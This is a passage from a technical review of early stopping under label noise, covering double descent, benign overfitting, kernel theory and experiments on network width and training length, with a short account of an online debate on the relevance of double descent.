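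Ali and colleagues proved that with this matching, the risk of gradient flow is at most 1.69 times that of ridge. The bound holds at every stopping time, for any inputs and any true coefficients, when risk is the error in the coefficients or in predictions on the training inputs. For predictions on new inputs, they proved it only on average over true coefficients that point in random directions. The constant is 1.2985 squared, because gradient flow can keep up to 1.2985 times as much of the noise as ridge does, while always leaving less of the signal unlearned.

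When early stopping and ridge regression each use their best setting, the average risk of early stopping is between 1 and 1.22 times that of ridge. In a simulation with 500 examples and 1,000 features, the ratio was only 1.0036.

The one-direction formula shows why ridge has the advantage in this average case. The best fraction to keep is *s*/(*s* + *v*), which ridge achieves when λ = *kv*/*s* and early stopping achieves at time ln(1 + *s*/*v*)/*k*. On average over random true coefficients, the signal *s* is the same in every direction and the noise *v* is inversely proportional to *k*. This makes *kv*/*s* constant, so a single λ is ideal for all directions, but the ideal stopping time still differs between them.

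A ridge penalty can keep a model from interpolating its noisy labels even when it is trained to convergence. Weight decay in a neural network is a similar penalty, so a small stopping gap in a network with strong weight decay may mean that the penalty already prevents much of the overfitting that early stopping would otherwise prevent.

### Guarantees for shallow networks

The idea that networks fit correct labels first also has a proof, under strong assumptions. *Gradient Descent with Early Stopping is Provably Robust to Label Noise* (Li, Soltanolkotabi and Oymak, 2019) assumes that inputs form tight clusters, each belonging to a single class, and that an adversary may change a limited share of the labels in every cluster. The network has one hidden layer with a smooth activation function, and gradient descent on squared error trains only the weights into that layer.

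If the hidden layer is wide enough, then with high probability the network predicts the true class for every input near a cluster centre at some early iteration. These inputs include all the wrongly labelled training examples, so the memorised fraction at that point is zero. The number of iterations needed is at most on the order of the number of clusters. The required width also depends on the clusters but does not grow with the number of examples.

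The proof splits the training error into a part due to the true labels and a part due to the corruption. Inputs in a cluster affect the network in nearly the same way, so their shared label lies in a few directions that the network learns quickly. Corrupted labels differ from the labels of neighbouring inputs and lie mostly in directions that it learns slowly. A second theorem shows that the network can give different outputs to two nearly identical inputs only if its weights move far from their starting values, and the required distance grows as the inputs get closer together.

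The theorem covers only low levels of label noise. It represents classes as numbers between −1 and 1, and requires the share of wrong labels in each cluster to be at most one eighth of the smallest distance between two classes. That allows 25% wrong labels for two classes at −1 and 1, but only 2.8% for ten evenly spaced classes. In Li, Soltanolkotabi and Oymak's MNIST experiments, an early-stopped network gave the true class for nearly all the training images even with half of the labels corrupted. They also note that a wide enough network will eventually fit the wrong labels, but they do not prove a lower bound on its test error at that point, so the theorem does not establish how much accuracy is lost by training longer.

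Han, Huang and colleagues (2025) proved a theorem about training with label noise in *On the Role of Label Noise in the Feature Learning Process*. In their model, each input has two patches, one containing a signal that identifies the class and the other containing random noise. Each label has a fixed probability, below one half, of being flipped to the other class. The network is a two-layer convolutional network with fixed output weights, trained by gradient descent on the logistic loss, the two-class version of the usual classification loss. The theorem requires the signal and noise to have comparable influence, the initial weights to be small, and the dimension of the patches to be larger than the square of the number of examples.

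In the first stage, the network learns the signal faster than the noise. By the end of that stage, it predicts the true class of every training example, including the mislabelled ones, and its test error is close to zero. The loss is then at least ln 2 on every mislabelled example and at most ln 2 on every other example. This supports methods such as Co-teaching, which treat a low loss as a sign of a correct label. In the second stage, the network lowers its remaining loss by memorising the noise patches of mislabelled examples. Once the training loss is close to zero, the test error is at least half the smaller of the two flip probabilities, so at least 10% if both classes have 20% of their labels flipped.

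The late damage depends on an unusual test distribution. Each test input contains the noise patch of a randomly chosen training example plus some fresh noise, and the proof's lower bound comes from the cases where that patch belonged to a mislabelled example. Han, Huang and colleagues chose this distribution to represent features that recur without determining the class, such as image backgrounds. Completely fresh patches of such high dimension would hardly overlap with the memorised ones, so the same argument would not give a lower bound. The theorem supports early stopping where test inputs resemble the particular training examples that have wrong labels. It covers only random label flips, not labelling errors that depend on the input.

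Montanari and Urbani (2025), in *Dynamical Decoupling of Generalization and Overfitting in Large Two-Layer Networks*, used methods from statistical physics to reach a similar conclusion for wide two-layer networks trained on numerical labels with added noise. The true label depends on a single direction in the input. At first the network finds that direction, and training and test error fall together. During a long middle period, test error stays roughly constant while training error falls slowly. The network then fits the noise and loses the direction, and its test error rises to that of a method with fixed features.

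Overfitting starts after a time proportional to the number of hidden units, measured on a scale where the step size also grows with the width. A wider network therefore overfits later. This could affect comparisons at the last epoch, because a training run of fixed length might end after a narrow network has begun to overfit but before a wide one has. Most of the analysis only approximates real networks, because it replaces the network's errors with a simpler random process that has the same averages and correlations, but two rigorous results support the overall picture.

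### When training to the end is best

These shallow-network results all favour stopping before interpolation or do not settle how the endpoint compares. In *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?*, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026) found a setting where the endpoint can be the best point in the run, even when many labels are unpredictable. They used the rules-and-facts model, which they had introduced with Farné earlier that year. Inputs are random points on a high-dimensional sphere. A fraction 1 − ε of the training labels follow a shared rule, which gives +1 on one side of a plane through the centre and −1 on the other. The remaining fraction ε are coin flips, called facts because the model can only memorise them individually. Half of the coin flips match the rule by chance, so ε = 20% means that 10% of the labels are wrong.

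The learner is a kernel method, which predicts the output for a new input as a weighted sum of that input's similarities to all the training examples. The kernel is a fixed formula for the similarity of two inputs, and training changes only the weights. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová considered kernels of the form *h*(*x*·*x*′/*d*), where *h* is a smooth function and *d* is the number of input dimensions. They let *d* and the number of examples *n* grow together with a fixed sample ratio *n*/*d*.

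Random points in high dimensions are almost at right angles to one another, which splits the kernel into two useful parts. The linear part, of strength μ₁² = *h*′(0), carries information between examples and learns the rule. The higher-order part has strength μ⋆² = *h*(1) − *h*(0) − *h*′(0). In the limit, it makes each training example similar only to itself, so the model can use it to fit an individual label with no direct effect on predictions for new inputs. The kernel angle γ measures the balance between the two:

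$$\tan\gamma = \frac{\mu_1}{\mu_\star}.$$

A large angle means that the linear part dominates. If there is no ridge penalty, whether to stop early depends only on how γ compares with a critical angle:

$$\tan\gamma_c = \left[\frac{\pi}{2(1-\varepsilon)^2}-1\right]^{-1/2}, \qquad\text{or equivalently}\qquad \sin\gamma_c = (1-\varepsilon)\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}.$$

The critical angle falls from 45.9° with 10% random labels to 23.5° with 50%, so noisier data make early stopping useful for more kernels. There are three regimes:

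- **Rule-dominated kernels (γ > γ_c).** Test error falls, reaches a minimum at a finite time and then rises, so early stopping helps.
- **Fact-dominated kernels (γ < γ_c).** Test error falls all the way to interpolation, but the final error is higher than a better-balanced kernel would achieve.
- **Critical kernels (γ = γ_c).** Test error falls all the way to interpolation, and the final error is the lowest that any kernel in the family reaches at any time.

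Take a kernel with an angle of π/5, or 36°. A Gaussian kernel, for which *h*(*r*) = exp[−η(1 − *r*)], has this angle when η is about 1.85. Solving the threshold formula for ε gives

$$\varepsilon_c = 1-\sqrt{\frac{\pi}{2}}\,\sin\frac{\pi}{5} \approx 0.263.$$

This kernel should train to interpolation if fewer than 26.3% of the labels are random, which makes about 13.2% of them wrong, and stop early if more are. But the benefit of stopping at the right moment is small. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová map it for this kernel over a range of noise levels and sample ratios, and the highest contour is at 0.4 percentage points, so the benefit stays below about half a point. For example, with half of the labels random and twice as many examples as dimensions, their formulas give a test error of 33.6% at interpolation, and no kernel in the family can get below 33.4% at any stopping time. A difference of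 that size could reverse the ranking of two models only if they were nearly tied.

Early stopping helps more for kernels further above the critical angle. With 10% random labels and 1.5 examples per dimension, a kernel at 72° has a test error of 26.8% at the end of training. The lowest possible error is 24.6%, and stopping at the best time comes close to it, so training to the end raises the error by about two percentage points.

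### Why the sample ratio drops out

The sample ratio changes the size of the error and the best stopping time, but it does not change which kernels need early stopping. To see why, let *z* measure how much the training inputs vary along a given direction, and let *r* = μ⋆²/μ₁². The model learns that direction at a rate proportional to *z* + *r*, so directions with small *z* come last. Late in training, each direction adds some variance to the predictions on new inputs and some alignment with the true rule. The ratio of variance to alignment is proportional to

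$$\frac{z+r_c}{z+r},$$

where *r_c* is the value of *r* for the critical kernel.

For a rule-dominated kernel, *r* is smaller than *r_c*, and the ratio is highest where *z* is small. The last directions learned are therefore the noisiest, and fully learning them makes predictions worse. For a fact-dominated kernel, the ratio is lowest where *z* is small, so learning the last directions improves predictions. The sample ratio affects how many directions there are of each size, but not whether this expression rises or falls with *z*. The effect of the starting weights fades too quickly to matter.

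The same boundary holds when the inputs vary more in some directions than in others, as long as no small group of directions dominates and the true rule is not aligned with particular directions. If the rule is aligned in this way, as is plausible for photographs, the boundary could move.

### Why the critical kernel is best at interpolation

The critical kernel achieves its optimum because its endpoint already contains the right amount of shrinkage. Suppose that a linear function of the input explains a share *a*² of the variation in the labels. The remaining 1 − *a*² behaves like noise, partly because some labels are random and partly because a straight line cannot reproduce a jump from −1 to +1. In a direction of size *z*, the signal is proportional to *a*² and the fitted noise to (1 − *a*²)/*z*. The best fraction to keep, *s*/(*s* + *v*), is therefore

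$$\frac{a^2}{a^2+(1-a^2)/z} = \frac{z}{z+r_c}, \qquad r_c = \frac{1-a^2}{a^2}.$$

Boncoraglio and Zdeborová used the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality to prove that these proportions give the lowest test error. When predicting on new inputs, a fully trained kernel keeps *z*/(*z* + *r*) of each direction, which gives exactly the optimal proportions when *r* = *r_c*. On the training examples, the higher-order part of the kernel makes up for what the shrunken linear part leaves out, so the model still fits every label. Stopping earlier multiplies each fraction by 1 − exp[−τ(*z* + *r*)], where τ is rescaled training time. This factor varies with *z* in a way that cannot produce the optimal proportions, so no early-stopped kernel matches the fully trained one at *r* = *r_c*.

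For a rule-dominated kernel, the right ridge penalty raises the effective value of *r* to *r_c* and achieves the lowest possible test error, but the model no longer interpolates the training data. Early stopping always falls slightly short of this optimum. A fact-dominated kernel already has too much shrinkage, so neither an ordinary ridge penalty nor early stopping can improve it.

Boncoraglio and Zdeborová checked their formulas by simulating complete Gaussian kernels on finite datasets with up to 4,000 input dimensions. The simulated errors matched the predicted curves. In their theory, interpolation means zero squared loss, which the model reaches only in the limit of infinite training time.

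### Benign overfitting and optimal interpolation

A large body of theory addresses the weaker question of whether a model can fit all its noisy labels and still predict well, which is called benign overfitting. Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019), in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, worked out when this happens for the interpolating solution with the smallest coefficients, which gradient descent reaches when started from zero. The number of directions unimportant for prediction must be much larger than the number of examples. The model can then spread the noise across so many directions that it has little effect on new predictions.

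Benign overfitting concerns how low the risk is at the end of training, while optimal interpolation means that no earlier stopping point has lower risk. Neither implies the other. In the one-direction formula with *s* = 1, *b* = 0 and *v* = 0.01, the endpoint has a risk of 0.0100, which is close to perfect, but the best stopping point has a risk of 0.0099. Conversely, a fact-dominated kernel does best at the end of training, yet its final error may be well above what another kernel could achieve.

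Benign overfitting is often the more useful property for comparing published scores, because if two models both finish training close to their peak scores, using final scores instead of peak scores can reverse their ranking only if they were nearly tied.

Benign overfitting also depends on its assumptions. Shamir (2022), in *The Implicit Bias of Benign Overfitting*, showed that it generally fails in linear regression when the true relationship is nonlinear, because the interpolating solution is biased towards the wrong answer. It can still occur in classification, where a biased numerical prediction may fall on the correct side of the boundary. According to *Benign Overfitting and the Geometry of the Ridge Regression Solution* (2025), the theory is most complete for linear regression with a correctly specified model and much less developed elsewhere, even for linear classifiers. *Benign Overfitting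 for General Norms and Distributions* (2026) shows that whether overfitting is benign also depends on the measure of coefficient size used in training, and that for some measures Gaussian and non-Gaussian data can give very different results.

### What the theory leaves unexplained

None of these results explains how deep networks behave. In the CIFAR-10 experiments that prompted their work, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová found that larger and deeper networks hardly deteriorated after fitting random labels. The critical kernel shows that this is possible, but its similarity formula is fixed in advance, whereas a deep network learns its own representation of the inputs. They did not show that deep networks learn anything like the critical balance, or how training might produce it. The theories in which features do change, those of Han, Huang and colleagues and Montanari and Urbani, cover only two-layer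 networks and predict that test error eventually rises.

The kernel theory also cannot explain the largest drops. The small digit networks lost about 30 points when 40% of their labels were wrong, compared with half a point in the π/5 example. One likely reason is that handwritten digits form clusters, so a test image may closely resemble a mislabelled training image. Random points on a high-dimensional sphere have no close neighbours, so a memorised label barely affects predictions for new inputs. But photographs also form clusters, so this would not explain why a larger network trained on them might avoid such a large drop.

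The theory also has little bearing on realistic annotation errors, because the random labels and added noise it assumes contain no pattern. If a network learns consistent errors as early as it learns correct labels, no stopping time could separate the two.

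## Controlled experiments on network size and training length

Experiments that vary network size and track accuracy over a long training run show that, when many labels are wrong, a larger network can be less accurate than a smaller one at the end of training and still match or beat it at the best epoch. Larger networks can memorise wrong labels more easily, but theory does not settle whether this makes larger deep networks generalise worse.

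### A peak in test error over width

In *Deep Double Descent*, Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019) trained many versions of ResNet18, an 18-layer image network, on CIFAR-10 with up to 20% of the labels wrong. Each wrong label was drawn uniformly from the other nine classes. The versions differed in width, the number of filters (small pattern detectors) in each layer. The first group of layers had *k* filters per layer and the later groups had 2*k*, 4*k* and 8*k*, with *k* = 64 in the standard network. In the main experiments, every network trained for 4,000 epochs with Adam and data augmentation (random cropping and mirroring of the images), but without weight decay or dropout.

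After 4,000 epochs, test error fell as width increased, rose to a peak, and then fell again, a pattern called model-wise double descent. The peak came at roughly the width where a network could only just fit its training labels, and adding label noise made it higher and moved it towards wider networks. OpenAI's *Deep double descent*, a short account of the same work, gives an intuitive explanation. A network just large enough to fit the training labels has effectively only one way to do so, and forcing it to fit incorrect labels ruins its predictions elsewhere. A much wider network can fit the same labels in many ways, some of which generalise well. Gradient descent tends to find those, though the researchers did not yet understand why.

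One of the headline plots needs converting before it is comparable with other results, because it scores networks against test labels that contain the same 15% noise as the training labels. If *e* is the error on correct labels and *p* is the noise rate, the error on noisy ten-class labels is

$$p + \left(1-\tfrac{10}{9}p\right)e.$$

At 15% noise, a perfect classifier would appear to have an error of 15%, and a true error of 10% would appear as 23.3%. Converting between true and apparent error does not change the ranking of the networks or the position of the peak.

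Nakkiran and colleagues relate the peak to a quantity that they call effective model complexity. For a training procedure *T*, this is the largest number of examples *n* that the procedure can fit with an average training error of at most ε:

$$\mathrm{EMC}(T)=\max\{\,n : \mathbb{E}_S[\mathrm{Error}_S(T(S))]\le\varepsilon\,\},$$

where *S* is a random training set of *n* examples. The procedure includes the architecture, the optimiser and the number of epochs, so training a network for longer raises its effective complexity, just as widening it does. Suppose that a network can fit 20,000 noisy examples in 50 epochs and 80,000 in 1,000 epochs. On a training set of 50,000, its effective complexity begins below the size of the dataset and ends above it.

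Their hypothesis is that raising the effective complexity lowers test error when the complexity is well below or well above the size of the training set, but may raise it when the two are about equal. They acknowledge that this is informal. They do not define how wide the critical range is, and they had no principled reason for setting the training error tolerance, ε, to 0.1. That tolerance is too loose at low noise rates. With 20% of the labels wrong, a network that gives the true class of every training image has a training error of 20%, so it must fit at least half of the wrong labels to meet the tolerance. With 10% wrong, it meets the tolerance without memorising any of them.

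At 20% label noise, how test error changed during training depended on network size. Small networks, which never came close to fitting the labels, improved throughout training. In medium-sized networks, which could barely fit the labels by the end, test error followed a U-shaped curve, so stopping early was best. Large networks improved, got worse as their training error approached zero, and then improved again. Nakkiran and colleagues also found this epoch-wise double descent when they changed the optimiser and the learning-rate schedule.

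The peak over width is a finding about last-epoch error. In an appendix, Nakkiran and colleagues plot test error for every combination of width and epoch, which also shows the lowest error each network reached. For five-layer convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 with 10% label noise, these lowest errors show no peak over width. So wherever last-epoch error rises with width, the smaller of two networks is better after the full run, but the larger is at least as good when each is at its best epoch. The amount of training data can have a similar effect. At the end of training, some translation models did worse with 18,000 training examples than with 4,000, but at the best epoch more data always helped. A practical stopping rule might not reach these best-epoch results.

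Early stopping does not always remove the peak. ResNet18s trained on CIFAR-100 with no added label noise still showed one when each was evaluated at its best epoch. But CIFAR-100 has label noise of its own, and Stephenson and Lee (2021) avoided it in *When and how epochwise double descent happens* because it has many more wrong or ambiguous labels than CIFAR-10. Nakkiran and colleagues regard label noise as a stand-in for any structure in the data that the model cannot capture. For example, wrong labels generated by a pseudorandom rule would be perfectly predictable in principle, but a network unable to discover the rule would behave as if they were random.

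### When the second descent is worth waiting for

A patience rule that stops after the first minimum can miss a lower second one. Stephenson and Lee studied when that happens, starting with a linear model in which the features that are quick to learn are noisy and the slow ones are free of noise. With just one feature of each kind, the risk takes the same form as in the least-squares theory:

$$R = s_1u_1^2 + v(1-u_1)^2 + s_2u_2^2.$$

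Here *s*₁ and *s*₂ are the signals in the fast and slow features, *v* is the fitted noise in the fast one, and *u*₁ and *u*₂ are the fractions still to be learned. If the speeds are very different, the fast feature reaches its best point before the model has learned anything about the slow one. The risk at this first minimum is *s*₁*v*/(*s*₁ + *v*) + *s*₂, and the risk at the end of training is *v*. Training to the end is therefore better when

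$$\frac{v^2}{s_1+v} < s_2.$$

With *s*₁ = 1 and *s*₂ = 0.2, for example, moderate noise (*v* = 0.3) produces a second descent that brings the risk to 0.30 by the end of training, below the first minimum of 0.43. Under heavy noise (*v* = 1), the final risk is 1.00, compared with 0.70 at the first minimum. In Stephenson and Lee's full model, which has a continuous range of learning speeds, a very small amount of noise produces no double descent. Double descent in their model also depends on the assumption that noise affects only the fast features, and it disappears when the noise is spread evenly over all of them.

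They then trained ResNet18s with SGD on CIFAR-10 at four widths and at noise rates from 0 to 10%, using ten seeds for each combination. Without added noise, test error fell throughout training at every width. The narrow networks (*k* = 4 and *k* = 32) showed little or no double descent at any noise rate. At the standard width of 64 and at 92, test error rose at 2.5% noise by about as much as it ordinarily fluctuated, and rose clearly at higher noise rates.

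Whether the first minimum or the end of training was better depended on both noise and width. The end of training was best at noise rates of 2.5% to 5% for *k* = 64, and at 2.5% to 7.5% for *k* = 92. At 10% noise, the first minimum was lower for both. At 7.5% noise, a patience rule would therefore have made the wider network worse than training to the end, but not the standard network (*k* = 64).

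These thresholds probably depend on the training recipe. Nakkiran and colleagues trained ResNets with Adam and report a case with 10% noise in which the final error was lower than the first minimum. Stephenson and Lee found the opposite at that noise rate with SGD. Nakkiran and colleagues also concluded that early stopping helps only in a fairly narrow range of network sizes, those that can barely fit the data. Stephenson and Lee's results at 10% noise are evidence against this, because early stopping helped even the widest networks they trained.

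Stephenson and Lee also tried to remove double descent by changing the data or the training procedure. In one experiment, they kept only the 100 largest principal components of the training images, which are mostly broad patterns and account for 90% of the variance. Double descent disappeared but test error was higher, which suggests that the discarded detail was useful and slow to learn. In another, they trained a network normally for some number of epochs, then replaced its final-layer weights with an approximation of the values they would reach after unlimited training on the network's current features. This removed double descent at noise rates up to 40%, and test error was no higher than with standard training. Stephenson and Lee consider this a counterexample to the effective complexity hypothesis, because test error does not peak when the procedure becomes able to fit the whole training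 set. The result also suggests that a poor score midway through training can be due more to an undertrained final layer than to bad features.

Test loss can begin its second descent very late in training. Kubo, Uda and Iida (2026), in *Deep Exploration of Epoch-Wise Double Descent in Noisy Data*, trained fully connected networks with two, four and six hidden layers on CIFAR-10 with 30% of the labels wrong. The largest trained for 100,000 epochs and the other two for a million. In the first 100 epochs, the largest network fitted only the correctly labelled images. It then fitted the wrong labels as well, and its test loss rose until about epoch 7,000, then began to fall. A typical 200-epoch schedule would end early in that rise, so its last-epoch score would reflect neither the first minimum nor the network's eventual state.

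The middle network's test loss did not rise, while the smallest network's rose and did not recover. Kubo and colleagues describe this as consistent with Nakkiran and colleagues' three regimes, but in those earlier experiments the medium-sized networks got worse and the small ones improved throughout. All three of Kubo and colleagues' networks had fitted the wrong labels about equally well by the end, so fitting them does not by itself determine whether test loss recovers. The larger networks were both wider and deeper, so the experiment cannot separate the effects of width and depth.

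### Weight decay and very wide networks

Xue, Whitecross and Mirzasoleiman (2022), in *Investigating the Impact of Model Width and Density on Generalization*, found that with enough label noise, test loss at the last epoch began to rise again at large widths, so an intermediate width was best. They call this rise the final ascent. It is an exception to the pattern of double descent, which suggests that the widest networks are safe choices even at the last epoch. They observed it in two-layer networks on MNIST and in convolutional networks and transformers on CIFAR images.

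Xue and colleagues probably evaluated their networks at the last epoch, though they do not say so. They give fixed training lengths, such as 200 epochs for the MNIST networks and 500 or 1,000 for ResNet34, a 34-layer relative of ResNet18, and do not describe a stopping rule or how they chose a checkpoint. Their main curves show test loss, with accuracy in an appendix, and loss can rise without a matching fall in accuracy.

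Their theory concerns fully trained models. It analyses ridge regression on random features, in which training adjusts only the last layer of a two-layer linear network. Let γ be the width divided by the input dimension, λ the rescaled ridge penalty, and κ the noise variance divided by the number of examples per input dimension. When the network is much wider than its input, the formulas simplify. The model keeps a fraction γ/(γ + λ) of each coefficient, and its risk is approximately

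$$\frac{\lambda^2+\kappa\gamma^2}{(\gamma+\lambda)^2}.$$

The risk is lowest when γ, the ratio of network width to input dimension, equals λ/κ. Widening the network strengthens the features, so a fixed penalty has less effect and the model fits more of the noise. With λ = 10 and κ = 0.5, the best width is 20 times the input dimension and gives a risk of about 0.33, while an extremely wide network has a risk of 0.5. The formula also explains why stronger regularisation makes the final ascent in risk more pronounced, a result that Xue and colleagues call surprising. A larger penalty lowers the risk at intermediate widths but has little effect on extremely wide networks.

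The same formula implies that early stopping would remove the final ascent in this limit. During training, the fraction of each coefficient that the model has learned grows from zero to γ/(γ + λ). Every network wider than the optimum passes through the ideal fraction, 1/(1 + κ). At their best epochs, all these networks would have the same risk of κ/(1 + κ). This result is deduced from a linear model, and Xue and colleagues' experiments do not test it because they report one score for each width.

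In the experiments, the form of the noise, the amount of data and the training method all affected whether the final ascent appeared:

- **Form of the noise.** On the full CIFAR-10 training set with 40% noise, it was absent for symmetric noise but present for asymmetric noise, which relabels trucks as cars and swaps cats with dogs, for example. Asymmetric noise produced it at rates as low as 30%.
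- **Amount of data.** At 60% noise, it appeared on MNIST with one twentieth of the training data, but not with half.
- **Robust training.** ELR, a method that discourages a network from departing from its own earlier predictions, produced it on the full CIFAR-10 set at only 40% symmetric noise. Without ELR, a fifth of the data and 60% noise had not been enough.

The effect of ELR matters when comparing methods for noisy labels, because a method could appear stronger or weaker depending on the network width the researchers used.

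Xue and colleagues also fixed a random share of the weights at zero, which reduced the number of trainable weights without narrowing the network. On photographs of cars with wrong labels from web searches, keeping an intermediate share of the weights gave the lowest test loss. The nominal noise rates of 40% and 80% were actually 29% and 71%, because many of the mislabelled images were no longer available or would not open.

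### Deep networks with little late loss

Boncoraglio and Zdeborová varied the network's depth as well as its size. Their training set had 7,000 CIFAR-10 images: 2,800 cats and 2,800 dogs with correct labels, and 1,400 automobiles each randomly labelled "cat" or "dog". They measured test error on 2,000 new cat and dog images, and memorisation error as the share of training automobiles whose random label the network had not yet learned.

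The experiments used a convolutional network with fixed random features, in which only the output layer was trained, convolutional networks with two, four and six layers, and residual networks with nominal depths of 16 and 28. Each type came in three sizes, with about 1, 10 and 100 trainable parameters per training image, so the largest had around 700,000. The networks with trainable features minimised squared error at a constant learning rate for 1,500 epochs, without augmentation or weight decay. The results are averages over 28 to 30 random seeds on one fixed dataset.

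In the fixed-feature networks and the smaller or shallower ones, test error reached a minimum and then rose as the network fitted the random labels on the automobiles. The larger, deeper networks reached their lowest test error only after fitting every one of these labels, and their test error barely rose afterwards. The number of parameters alone cannot explain this difference, because shallow and deep networks with similar numbers of parameters behaved differently.

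"Interpolation" here means zero classification error on the random labels. The squared training loss was above zero and still falling slowly after 1,500 epochs, so these runs do not show what would happen at zero loss. The upward bias in peak accuracy also matters when stopping gaps are this small, because one checkpoint's score on 2,000 test images has a standard error of about 0.9 points at 80% accuracy. Averaging over the seeds before picking the peak reduces this bias.

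The result held under a more conventional recipe with the usual classification loss, random crops and flips, and a learning rate that rose and then decayed. Five architectures, each with about 2.7 million parameters, trained for up to 2,000 epochs on a slightly smaller dataset, and all reached a nearly constant test error after fitting every random label. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová also varied the number of training images from 1,536 to 9,216 and the share of randomly labelled images from 0 to 80% for the 16-layer residual network. These changes affected how accurate the network became, but its accuracy still did not fall substantially late in training.

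All these experiments applied label noise to images of automobiles, which never appeared in the test set. As a control, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová replaced the automobiles with 1,400 extra images of cats and dogs, labelled at random. With squared error, the deeper networks of the two larger sizes still reached their lowest average test error after fitting all the random labels. Their test error then rose less than that of the fixed-feature and two-layer networks, though some architectures had a visible gap between their lowest and final error. With the conventional recipe, all five architectures stayed close to their best test error.

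This control is better evidence about ordinary label noise than the automobile experiments are. In ordinary label noise, the wrong labels belong to the same classes as the test images. The control supports the claim that depth and size can make late loss small, but gives less support to the claim that the loss disappears.

### Why ten-class benchmarks could show larger losses

These losses are small compared with the 30.6-point fall in the two-layer digit networks when 40% of the labels were wrong. Part of the difference may come from how many wrong labels could affect predictions on the test images. To estimate this effect roughly, suppose a network starts at 90% test accuracy and then reproduces the label errors on new images, at the same rate as in the training set and independently of its own mistakes. If a share *q* of the labels in the tested classes is wrong, accuracy falls to 0.9(1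 − *q*) + 0.1*q* with two classes, and to 0.9(1 − *q*) + 0.1*q*/9 with ten classes and symmetric noise.

| Training set | Wrong labels in the tested classes | Accuracy if the network repeats them | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cats and dogs, random labels on automobiles only | 0% | 90.0% | 0 |
| Cats and dogs, 20% of them labelled at random | 10% | 82.0% | 8.0 |
| Ten classes, 10% symmetric noise | 10% | 81.1% | 8.9 |
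| Ten classes, 40% symmetric noise | 40% | 54.4% | 35.6 |

The share of wrong labels in the tested classes matters most in this calculation. In the automobile experiments that share was zero, even when 80% of the training set had random labels, because every cat and dog was labelled correctly. In the control it was about 10%, because a random choice between two labels is right half the time. The number of classes makes little difference by itself. With 10% of labels wrong, the fall is 8.0 points for two classes and 8.9 for ten.

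The digit networks came fairly close to repeating their training errors in full. At 40% noise, the ten-class formula predicts a fall of 38.4 points from their peak of 96.5%, and accuracy actually fell 30.6 points, or 80% of that. At 20% noise, it fell 11.8 points, or 61% of the predicted 19.4. The deep networks in the cat-and-dog control had much less accuracy to lose, but they also seem to have repeated fewer of their training errors, since most of them stayed close to their best accuracy.

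Sample size probably does not explain the difference. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová's training sets were much smaller than the full CIFAR-10 set of 50,000 images, and Xue and colleagues found that having less data worsened the harm from noise in very wide networks. Changing the sample size directly also made little difference to the late loss, though this was shown only for random labels on automobile images.

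Training length may matter more. In Nakkiran and colleagues' experiments on ten classes with 20% noise, large networks got worse before they improved again, and Kubo and colleagues' largest network took thousands of epochs to begin recovering. A benchmark that ends after 200 or 300 epochs may therefore measure a network while it is still getting worse. Depth may also matter, because the digit networks had only two hidden layers, and shallow networks lost more in Boncoraglio and Zdeborová's experiments too.

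None of these studies tests the explanations against one another. One could test them directly by training Boncoraglio and Zdeborová's deep networks on all ten classes with 40% of the labels wrong, for the same 1,500 epochs, and reporting peak and last-epoch accuracy.

### The dispute over relevance

Researchers disagree about whether double descent matters outside experiments designed to produce it. In *Inductive biases stick around* (2019), the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger, writing as evhub, argued that it reveals what kind of solution training favours. Among networks that fit every training label, the training data cannot explain why the larger ones generalise better, so the difference must come from the inductive bias of training, its tendency to find some solutions more readily than others. If that bias is roughly towards simplicity, Hubinger reasoned, larger networks with zero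 training error are in a meaningful sense simpler than smaller ones. This mattered to Hubinger because one worry in AI safety is that training might favour simple, compact systems that pursue objectives of their own.

The commenter samsamoa objected that double descent appears only when training runs "far longer than necessary". Samsamoa wrote that all realistic settings use early stopping, and that with early stopping, performance always improves with more data and larger models. Hubinger agreed that early stopping would remove the peak, but replied that the endpoint still helps explain why larger models are better. In Hubinger's view, they have better inductive biases as well as more capacity. Samsamoa answered that both factors probably improve performance smoothly across all sizes, without a sharp change between regimes.

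Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, accepted that double descent occurs in some situations but doubted that it occurs in the vast majority of realistic ones. Shah also expected powerful AI systems to have too few parameters to fit all their training data, in which case the behaviour of models beyond the interpolation threshold would not matter much.

The experiments support samsamoa's main point but not the word "always". Early stopping removed the peak in test error across network widths in most of Nakkiran and colleagues' settings, but not for ResNet18s on CIFAR-100. In Stephenson and Lee's experiments, some wide networks would have done worse with a simple stopping rule than with training to the end. Early stopping is also far from universal in research on noisy labels, where researchers usually average results over the last ten epochs and so may score a network near a peak in test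 error.

Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025), in *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, take a middle position. They class double descent as an edge case because ordinary regularisation, including early stopping, usually prevents it, and because it generally does not appear when researchers scale up language models or vision transformers. They see little value in explaining it for its own sake, but think it is a useful test of broader theories. One of their examples is Heckel and Yilmaz's method of adjusting step sizes layer by layer, which came out of work on double descent. Wilson (2025), in *Position*, argues that double descent is not unique to neural networks or especially mysterious, and that long-standing theories of generalisation can explain it.

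Hubinger's claim that larger networks are simpler is partly testable, but the result depends on what "simple" means. Another commenter, John Maxwell, pointed out that people use the word both for smooth functions, whose output changes gradually with the input, and for functions with a short description, and that a function can be one without the other. Xue and colleagues measured something close to smoothness. They trained convolutional networks of different widths for 200 epochs to distinguish dogs from aeroplanes, then computed an upper bound on how sharply each network's output could change. As width increased, the bound fell when the labels were correct, as Hubinger's argument would suggest, but rose when 40% of the labels were noisy. An upper bound is only indirect evidence of smoothness, and some networks may not have fitted their labels within 200 epochs. Even so, the result counts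 against assuming that larger networks find smoother solutions when many labels are wrong.

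## Tests of stopping rules that need no clean labels

Early stopping makes late losses irrelevant only if someone can find the best epoch. A team without correct test labels needs another signal that identifies roughly the same checkpoint. One possible signal is accuracy on held-out examples whose labels are as unreliable as the training labels. Several other rules hold out no data and use signals from the training run instead.

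### What a noisy validation set measures

Suppose that a checkpoint has clean accuracy *a* on a problem with *K* classes, and that symmetric noise has given a share *p* of the held-out examples a wrong label. The checkpoint's prediction can match the recorded label in two ways. Either the prediction and the label are both correct, which has probability (1 − *p*)*a*, or both are wrong and happen to name the same class, which has probability *p*(1 − *a*)/(*K* − 1). The expected accuracy on noisy labels is therefore

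$$A = (1-p)\,a + \frac{p\,(1-a)}{K-1}.$$

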